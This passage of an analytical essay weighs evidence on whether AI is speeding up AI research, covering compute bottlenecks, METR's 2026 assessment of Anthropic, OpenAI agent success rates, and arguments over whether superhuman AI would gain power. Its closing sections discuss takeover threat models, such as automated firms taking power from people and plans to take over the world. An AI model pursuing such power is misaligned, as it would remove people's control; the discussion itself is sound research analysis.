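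Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI by a University of Chicago team, reports on a literature review and some small tests. The team found that researchers could not have discovered the largest past advances on small models and then scaled them up, because developing and validating them took a great deal of compute. But those researchers did not have millions of assistants looking for a test that needed less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument from such advances suggestive but based on shaky evidence.

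Choosing better experiments could also save compute. Automated researchers could check every design for errors, predict which ideas will fail, and stop a run as soon as the outcome is clear. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but having better researchers is different from having more of them. The formula doesn't account for that difference, and the estimates from factories cover only additional workers.

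Davidson bases his argument about time on economic history. Over a year or two, a factory that adds workers but not machines gains little. Over decades, firms invent ways of working that suit the labour they have, and ρ seems to rise towards zero. He suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That estimate may be too short, because finding out which methods work also takes experiments, which are the scarce input.

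Davidson's objection to extrapolation is harder to answer. Economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody knows whether ρ would stay the same over such a range. This uncertainty undermines confident claims that limited compute will stop an intelligence explosion. It also undermines Davidson's own estimate of a 10% to 40% chance that, despite bottlenecks, software gains alone would be worth at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

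### Weak links

Compute for experiments is only one possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also consider human labour, compute for running the AI researchers, and compute for training the next model. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) focuses mainly on human labour. Jones also developed the research equation in the previous section. He and Tonetti treat production as a chain of essential tasks, so output depends most on the tasks that go worst.

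If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity at tasks that make up a third of the economy's costs would raise output by only 18%. If machines completely took over 95% of tasks, output would rise about 3.6-fold. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%.

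Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. In the slower simulation, futures with and without an eventual explosion look the same for the next 75 years, so slow growth now would be poor evidence against a later explosion.

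The dates in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* are much less reliable than its logic. The paper uses ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when each task became automated, a measurement it calls "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what the tool reported, the paper's minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper's economy also includes work that AI research can do without, such as running a kindergarten, so a developer might automate every task in its laboratory decades before anyone automates every task in the economy. The paper is therefore better evidence about economic growth than about a software runaway, which depends on whether any essential research task will remain hard to automate.

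*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the gap between their forecasts largely to weak links. People who expect AI to do every task in the long run expect no weak links to remain, while those who expect a few tasks to be left over focus almost entirely on them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring some dangers closer, because an attacker has to break only one link to do great damage.

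### Judgement and rationing inside laboratories

Jones's example of a task left to people is deciding which hypothesis to test. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has helped train language models, makes a similar point from experience in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He was responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI makes AI research twice as fast at first and eventually at least 100 times as fast.

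Lambert thinks such speed-ups would be possible only if research consisted mostly of writing code and making it efficient. In practice, he writes, researchers look through data, build intuitions and start expensive training runs on a hunch. His own team found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also made its model better at mathematics, and he calls this a lucky find that they would not have made by trying to raise a score. AI systems are good at improving a number by trial and error, but he doubts that this would ever have given anyone the idea of training GPT-3.

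Lambert also argues from how companies allocate compute. It is scarce in every leading laboratory, and most of it goes to fairly safe improvements for the next model, so he thinks managers are unlikely to let automated researchers spend billions of dollars' worth on their own ideas. But this is a choice, and managers would probably change it if the automated researchers' ideas turned out better than the staff's. OpenAI has already shifted much more of its research compute to running coding models, as the previous section described.

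A commenter on the post replies that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. In that forecast, automating all the coding makes research only about five times faster, and the commenter would guess three. A 25-fold speed-up comes later, when AI surpasses people at all of AI research, including the messy parts, and does the work of about eight million researchers. Even this very fast forecast assumes a severe bottleneck. The remaining dispute is over whether AI will acquire research judgement and how long that will take. Lambert has reason to doubt that it will, since developers train models mostly on results that a computer can check, but he does not show that such training cannot produce judgement.

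### Many agents in parallel

In a follow-up essay, Ramez Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This gap fits Lambert's description and is what a shortage of compute for experiments would produce. But these figures do not show how much better each experiment was, so they do not measure the gain in progress.

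Naam mainly examines how results grow with the number of agents. If results grow as a power of that number, doubling them takes four times as many agents at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many at 0.2, and 1,024 times as many at 0.1. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only the same fixed amount. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large teams points to logarithmic returns or less on harder problems. Such returns would be too weak to sustain a runaway if each further doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

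Naam contrasts this with a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times faster. That corresponds to an exponent (λ) of about 1.4, compared with 0.6 in the previous section's examples. He is right to ask for evidence for such a generous assumption. But experiments with today's agents on fixed problems don't directly measure λ, because a research programme can also divide its agents among thousands of different questions.

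OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem seems to count against Naam's argument. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of uninterrupted work by a single agent. Naam replies that we can't infer from the number of agents how much the later ones contributed. Perhaps a thousand would have been enough, or perhaps the last few thousand were necessary.

Agents may also get better at working together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who says the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to reach goals jointly. Earlier teams of agents mostly followed structures that people had designed, so measurements of those teams may understate what agents trained this way can do, although they remain prone to groupthink.

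The economist Phil Trammell models this possibility in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts from the fact that two teams that discover the same thing have produced only one discovery. He also points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps must follow others. Standard models of research have no such limit, so they allow progress at any speed, given enough researchers.

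Trammell identifies two sources of the limit in AI research. Parts of an experiment must wait for earlier parts, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. Researchers must also combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems have an advantage in this coordination because a new copy starts with everything the others know, and Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. But he shares Naam's worry that today's copies think too much alike, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

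The limit can rise as tools for dividing and combining work improve. If it rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual conditions for an intelligence explosion apply. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still comes, but later. If it rises even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continual acceleration. Trammell does not claim to know which will happen and says hardly anyone has studied the question.

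### How to measure the bottleneck

Modellers still have to guess these values or leave them out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its model cannot describe how a shortage of experimental compute might prevent a runaway.

Experiments could be more informative than company records, because staff, compute and model size all rise together in those records. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same task, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. A combined experiment would vary the number of agents and the compute budget independently.

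Assuming equal weights on agents and compute and no loss from duplicated work, ρ would be near −1 if 100 times more agents with the same compute achieved only twice as much, and near −0.2 if they achieved six times as much. Groups given 100 times more of both inputs would test the assumption about duplication. If their gains were also far less than a hundredfold, the cause would be duplication, poor coordination or a task with few easy improvements left, rather than a shortage of compute.

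The experimenters would then have to test the discoveries on much larger models, since a trick that helps only NanoGPT is little evidence about frontier research. Ho and Whitfill note that a full-scale test needs as much compute as a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

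## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

Until someone runs such experiments, the best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from AI companies' internal records. Outsiders had seen little of those records before METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the same month, OpenAI reported a result compatible with that conclusion: its agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

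### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the period from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

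The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Most of the METR team judged from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

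The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

How large the speed-up looks depends on which models the analysis includes and how it treats them:

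| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The confidence interval in the first row is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, changing the assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

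METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the steep rise since October 2025 is not real. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. These models are important evidence because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. The newer models make that reading less plausible, but three models from one company over a few months are a small sample.

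METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. AECI also favours tasks whose results are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become.

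Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would report its own analysis in the following weeks.

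The redacted evidence may well support a doubling, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors, but a finding that AI had doubled its pace of progress would commit it to stricter safety measures.

### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from expanding training compute faster than before. This only partly answers the objection that the company was simply spending more, because a company also spends money on experiments and on running AI agents for its staff.

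Other causes are harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain how long it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share.

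Even if AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, it has not doubled the pace by itself. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it (2/1.2). If the pace rose only to 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

Most of this help still comes from AI assisting people. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that tests of ideas used to take a day or two to set up, so staff left some ideas untried, and that with AI they now test far more. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but part of the gain may be one-off. Once staff have tested the best of the ideas they used to skip, the rest may be less valuable.

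### Feeling faster and being faster

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the company's models show. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, their average answer in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

More formal surveys have had problems too. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model in question posed very little risk of automating research, but mainly because of other evidence.

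METR's own trial shows why self-reports need checking. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers for 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The sample was small, and people who know a project well may gain less from AI than newcomers do.

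The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial was hard to repeat. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) announced new data on how much AI speeds up programmers. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others withheld tasks for which they wanted to use it. Results from the remaining tasks probably understate how useful AI is. The 19% slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how AI affects researchers in late 2026, though it is good evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

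Counting code avoids relying on developers' impressions of their productivity, but the amount of code can grow faster than productivity does. Anthropic reported that its developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to The Decoder, the company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In late 2025, code written by Claude was also somewhat worse than code written by Anthropic's staff.

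Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure nevertheless implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in research and can partly replace the other inputs (ρ = 0 in the previous section's formula), eight times as much code brings twice as much research (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa assumes, however, that each line is as good and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code does only four times as much work, and research output in this example rises by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

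OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. *Research acceleration* reports median answers of 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff.

These answers suggest a much smaller benefit than the Slack polls do. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research and labour one third, again with ρ = 0, a team that loses 30% of its compute keeps 79% of its research input (0.7^(2/3)), and a team that loses 40% of its staff keeps 84% (0.6^(1/3)). Agents that exactly made up for these losses would raise research input by 27% and 19% respectively. These numbers are rough, because the questions were hypothetical and the weights may not suit a single team. But someone who feels 12 times as productive with agents might be expected to give up more compute or staff to keep them.

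### Anthropic's warning threshold

These measurements matter because Anthropic has promised to strengthen its security and monitoring when AI dramatically speeds up its research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions for this promise to apply. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation must be a plausible cause of the change.

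In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the company was less definite in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, which makes "less than two" accurate but misleading.

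METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic says in its share-offering documents only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

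The case that the pace of AI progress has doubled depends on the baseline. Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR uses a period that it suspects may have been unusually slow. Against a faster baseline, recent progress would be less than double. However, the rule does not require AI to have caused the entire doubling, so Anthropic could meet it even if AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.7.

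### How much agents can do alone

OpenAI's data concern a different question, which is how often an agent finishes a research task without help. On tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, the company has put the success rate at 86%. Longer tasks go worse, but their success rates have risen quickly:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
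| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate varied widely with the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI estimated these figures from its own records, and nobody outside the company has checked them. But the figures come from real research rather than from tasks chosen because a computer could grade them.

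In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses similar figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents do much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He notes that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He says little about Anthropic because it has not released comparable data.

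He is right that extrapolated benchmark scores give a poor picture of what an agent can do unsupervised. But the same OpenAI data also show fast progress. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. At these lower success rates, the length of task they can handle more than doubled in seven months. Reliability seems to be improving more slowly than the ability to succeed sometimes, and people need reliability before they can stop checking an agent's work.

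Anthropic's index of the share of its research that Claude leads has risen even faster, to the 26% in August mentioned at the start. This figure should be treated with caution because the company used its own models to rate the work. The remaining 74% may also include the hardest and most important parts.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. The index rose by 25 percentage points in five months, and at that rate it would reach 100% in November 2027. On an S-shaped curve, where the odds multiply by the same factor in each period, it would reach 92% as early as January 2027. If the remaining tasks are much harder for AI, progress could stall well below both levels.

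In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), outside researchers Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

This is some of the best evidence for Lambert's point that research needs more than good code. Two papers are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may judge another answer strictly. Newer models might also do better. But the study tested open-ended research directly, which AECI does not.

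These limits may become harder to measure as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research needs are also becoming harder to measure. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer register further gains.

### Why assistance can work before autonomy

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its answer takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the person does the whole task after each failure, the average time falls to just under two hours:

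20 minutes + 0.54 × 180 minutes = 117 minutes

The person completes such tasks about 1.5 times as fast, or faster if a failed attempt leaves something useful or several agents can work in parallel.

The same agent would be nearly useless for a long project if nobody checked its work. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and each must succeed, the agent has about a 0.04% chance of finishing (0.46^10). This is LeCun's argument about multiplying errors, applied to tasks instead of words. A person who checks each result stops the errors from multiplying, and most researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI still work this way.

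The gain therefore also depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. If a person needs two hours to find out whether a three-hour task went well, using the agent wastes more time than it saves. Checking time may explain part of the 19% slowdown in METR's early trial, and it makes agents more useful for tasks that a computer can check. An improvement in reliability could bring a sudden gain, because people could stop checking some kinds of work altogether.

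### Which sceptical claims look weaker

The claim that AI tools do little for AI research was reasonable in early 2025 and is hard to defend now. Even if the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, AI probably contributed to it. The findings also undermine the view that AI cannot speed up research much until it has good judgement, because people can supply the judgement while AI does more of the other work.

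Strict versions of the compute bottleneck also look weaker. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubled pace rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have proposed. The published numbers support him, but only narrowly. They can be compared with the ceilings in the previous section as follows:

1. Suppose better software and more training compute each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress.
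2. If the total pace doubles while compute grows as before, software progress has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5.
3. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, software progress without it would be 0.7. AI has therefore made software progress about 2.1 times as fast (1.5/0.7).
4. At ρ = −1, even unlimited research labour could only double research input, or raise it by half if compute has a weight of two thirds. A factor of 2.1 is just above both ceilings.

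With an overall speed-up of 1.4, the factor in step 3 falls to about 1.6, which is below the higher ceiling. The comparison also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster than before, but METR's published finding covers only training compute. Either way, the measurements don't rule out milder bottlenecks, because at ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is about 2.8 to 5.7, depending on the weight of compute, and Anthropic has not reached it. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute may slow research later.

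METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within the next 12 months. That counts somewhat against Dettmers, who said in December 2025 that scaling had one or two more years left. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Twelve months is also too short to test forecasts of a slowdown in 2028 or later.

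The findings are less informative about diminishing returns. Davidson notes that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and this is evidence of higher returns to research than he had expected. The evidence is weaker if AI caused most of the acceleration by adding labour. It also doesn't show whether returns will stay that high once developers have made the easiest gains from reinforcement learning.

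### A doubled rate and a runaway

A feedback loop too weak to cause a runaway can still double the pace of progress. Let s be the strength of the loop, as in the section on returns to research, and suppose that progress would run at a pace of 1 without any help from AI. The models that this progress produces help researchers and add s to the pace. The extra progress produces still better models, which add s², and so on:

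pace = 1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s), if s is below 1

The pace eventually doubles and stays there if s = 0.5, and becomes five times as fast if s = 0.8, which would be dramatic but not a runaway. The sum grows without limit only when s reaches 1.

The formula can be turned around to estimate s from METR's figures. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case, the results are:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up without AI | AI's own factor | Implied loop strength (s) |
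|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.53 |

Most of these values fall between Naam's estimate of about 0.1 to 0.2 and the 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. They are probably too low, because the formula gives the pace after the loop has had its full effect, and Anthropic's models improved too recently for that to have happened. A loop with a value already above 1 would also double the pace at some point as it accelerated, so one year's data cannot rule it out.

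Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simple version of such a calculation assumes that the pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate. Anthropic made the last two years' worth in one year, so the next would take six months, the one after that three months, and the whole infinite series would end within a year. The result depends on the doublings continuing, and so far there has been at most one.

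Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, because models are better at it than he had realised and are improving faster. He has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately, since that depends on whether AI systems that improve AI can keep accelerating progress with a fixed amount of compute, whereas Anthropic's compute was still growing.

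Another year of scores would help separate these possibilities. If the pace rose in October 2025 and then held steady, AECI should rise about as much from October 2026 to October 2027 as in the year before. If the acceleration is compounding, AECI should rise much more. That would strengthen the case for a runaway, especially if growth in staff and compute had not also sped up.

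## Why superhuman ability might not bring power or rapid change

Even if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds and a laboratory has superhuman AI within a few years, some researchers would expect the world outside to change slowly, or people to stay in charge of it. These impact objections assume better models than today's, so they do not depend on the weakness of current systems.

### Four stages between a model and its effects

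The best-known argument of this kind comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people and organisations keep control. They do not use "normal" to mean minor, and Narayanan told Mounk in the interview *Arvind Narayanan* that neither of them is an AI sceptic.

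Their argument separates four stages, which Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sets out roughly as follows:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last details of a working product |
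| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A language model can pass the bar exam, for example, but legal work involves more than answering exam questions. A product for lawyers also has to avoid inventing cases. Lawyers then have to learn which of its answers to check, and law firms and courts have to change their procedures. A more capable model helps with the exam and with part of the product development, but does little to speed up adoption by lawyers, firms and courts.

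Counting users overstates how much has changed. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of that time, labour productivity would rise by about 0.1% to 0.9%, the range he gives.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that some readers were wrong to warm to their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. They predict slow effects even if abilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about their view. They wrote that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the systems, where AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

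The newsletter also separates their argument about the economy from their argument about safety. On the economy, they argue that better abilities will not overcome the barriers to adoption. On safety, they argue that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right aims, and that this does not seem particularly hard. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other, so evidence of slow adoption is not evidence that control is easy.

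Their statements from 2026 leave more room for surprises. The abstract of Narayanan's May talk, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), calls the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously". In his July ICML keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that the framework holds unless or until there is a discontinuity. AI as Normal Technology's summary of the keynote gives recursive self-improvement as an example, though he told the audience he was not losing sleep over it.

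This exception is important. In 2025 he and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, and conceded only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. They also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That view is harder to maintain after METR's findings at Anthropic, at least if recursive self-improvement is meant in the weak sense, because AI now does part of the research that improves it.

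### What the adoption figures show

Data up to late 2026 mostly fit their account of the economy. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At half a percentage point a month, it would take another 56 months for half of all firms to use AI, or about 40 months if adoption follows an S-shaped curve. But most firms are small, so the share of firms using AI is a poor guide to how much of the economy uses it.

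Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey, a consultancy, reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share could stay flat even if gains grew at companies that already had them. Competition may also force companies to pass gains on to customers as lower prices, so profits are a late and incomplete sign of change.

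Research on software gives a better idea of where the gains disappear. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law, the rule about slow steps from the section on research bottlenecks, would give this result if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times faster:

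1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3

The calculation is only illustrative, because more activity does not necessarily mean faster work, but it shows that a large gain in one task can produce a modest gain in finished products. Downloads depend on whether people want more software, which faster coding does not change.

These figures do not show whether the delay comes from the outside world or from the models. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly blame habits, organisations and laws. Dwarkesh Patel concluded in 2025 that companies were slow to adopt AI because the models could not do ordinary human work. If he was right, slow adoption is partly due to the weakness of current models and could end when they improve. Users would have to adjust much less to a system that could join a company like a remote employee than to a chatbot.

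One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggests how quickly some barriers can fall. They note that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models for nearly a year after their release. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, puts daily use at under 1% of free users and under 7% of paying users. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change removed a barrier that had looked like slow human habit. A product change would not rewrite a law or rebuild a hospital, so their argument is stronger for the last stage than for the early ones.

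*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to any use of early evidence. It argues that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict gradual effects in 2026, but so would many people who expect an explosion later.

### Intelligence and power

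Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people owe their abilities more to tools and knowledge than to biology, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI often makes people more capable too.

Grace makes a similar point by comparing a genius in the Stone Age with an average American today. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the difference comes from what other people have discovered and built. Grace concludes that we should not expect a system somewhat smarter than a person to out-invent a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

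Within a society, too, intelligence seems to bring only modest advantages. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

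The example also suggests a reply, because the country benefited from all that inventiveness even though Trevithick did not. A reader of Patel's essay points out that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI system could work together toward shared goals, which would make them more like a country than a lone inventor. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. That would be slower than one machine outwitting humanity, but it could still take power away from people unless they kept control of the firms.

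Grace argues that AI systems would probably not receive wages, so the money they earned would go to their owners. People could also deny them property, votes and positions of trust. She adds that the usual argument for expecting catastrophe from AI would apply equally well to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual. Corporations cause harm, but people have more or less kept them under control. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people inside a corporation can refuse an order or warn the public, and a fully automated firm would have no such people.

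### A company chief and a chess player

Computers now beat every human chess player, so it may seem natural that they will also beat every company chief. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, explain why they doubt it. Both are computer scientists, and they wrote the essay when GPT-3 was still a leading example of a language model. They assume for the sake of argument that a system will far surpass all people in many fields. Their case runs as follows:

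1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict a complicated system, the less certain the prediction. Beyond some point, even the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
2. Extra skill is therefore worth little in plans that depend on the distant future.
3. Taking over the world would require such a plan.
4. The system's opponents would be people with powerful AI tools of their own, which would have only short-term goals.
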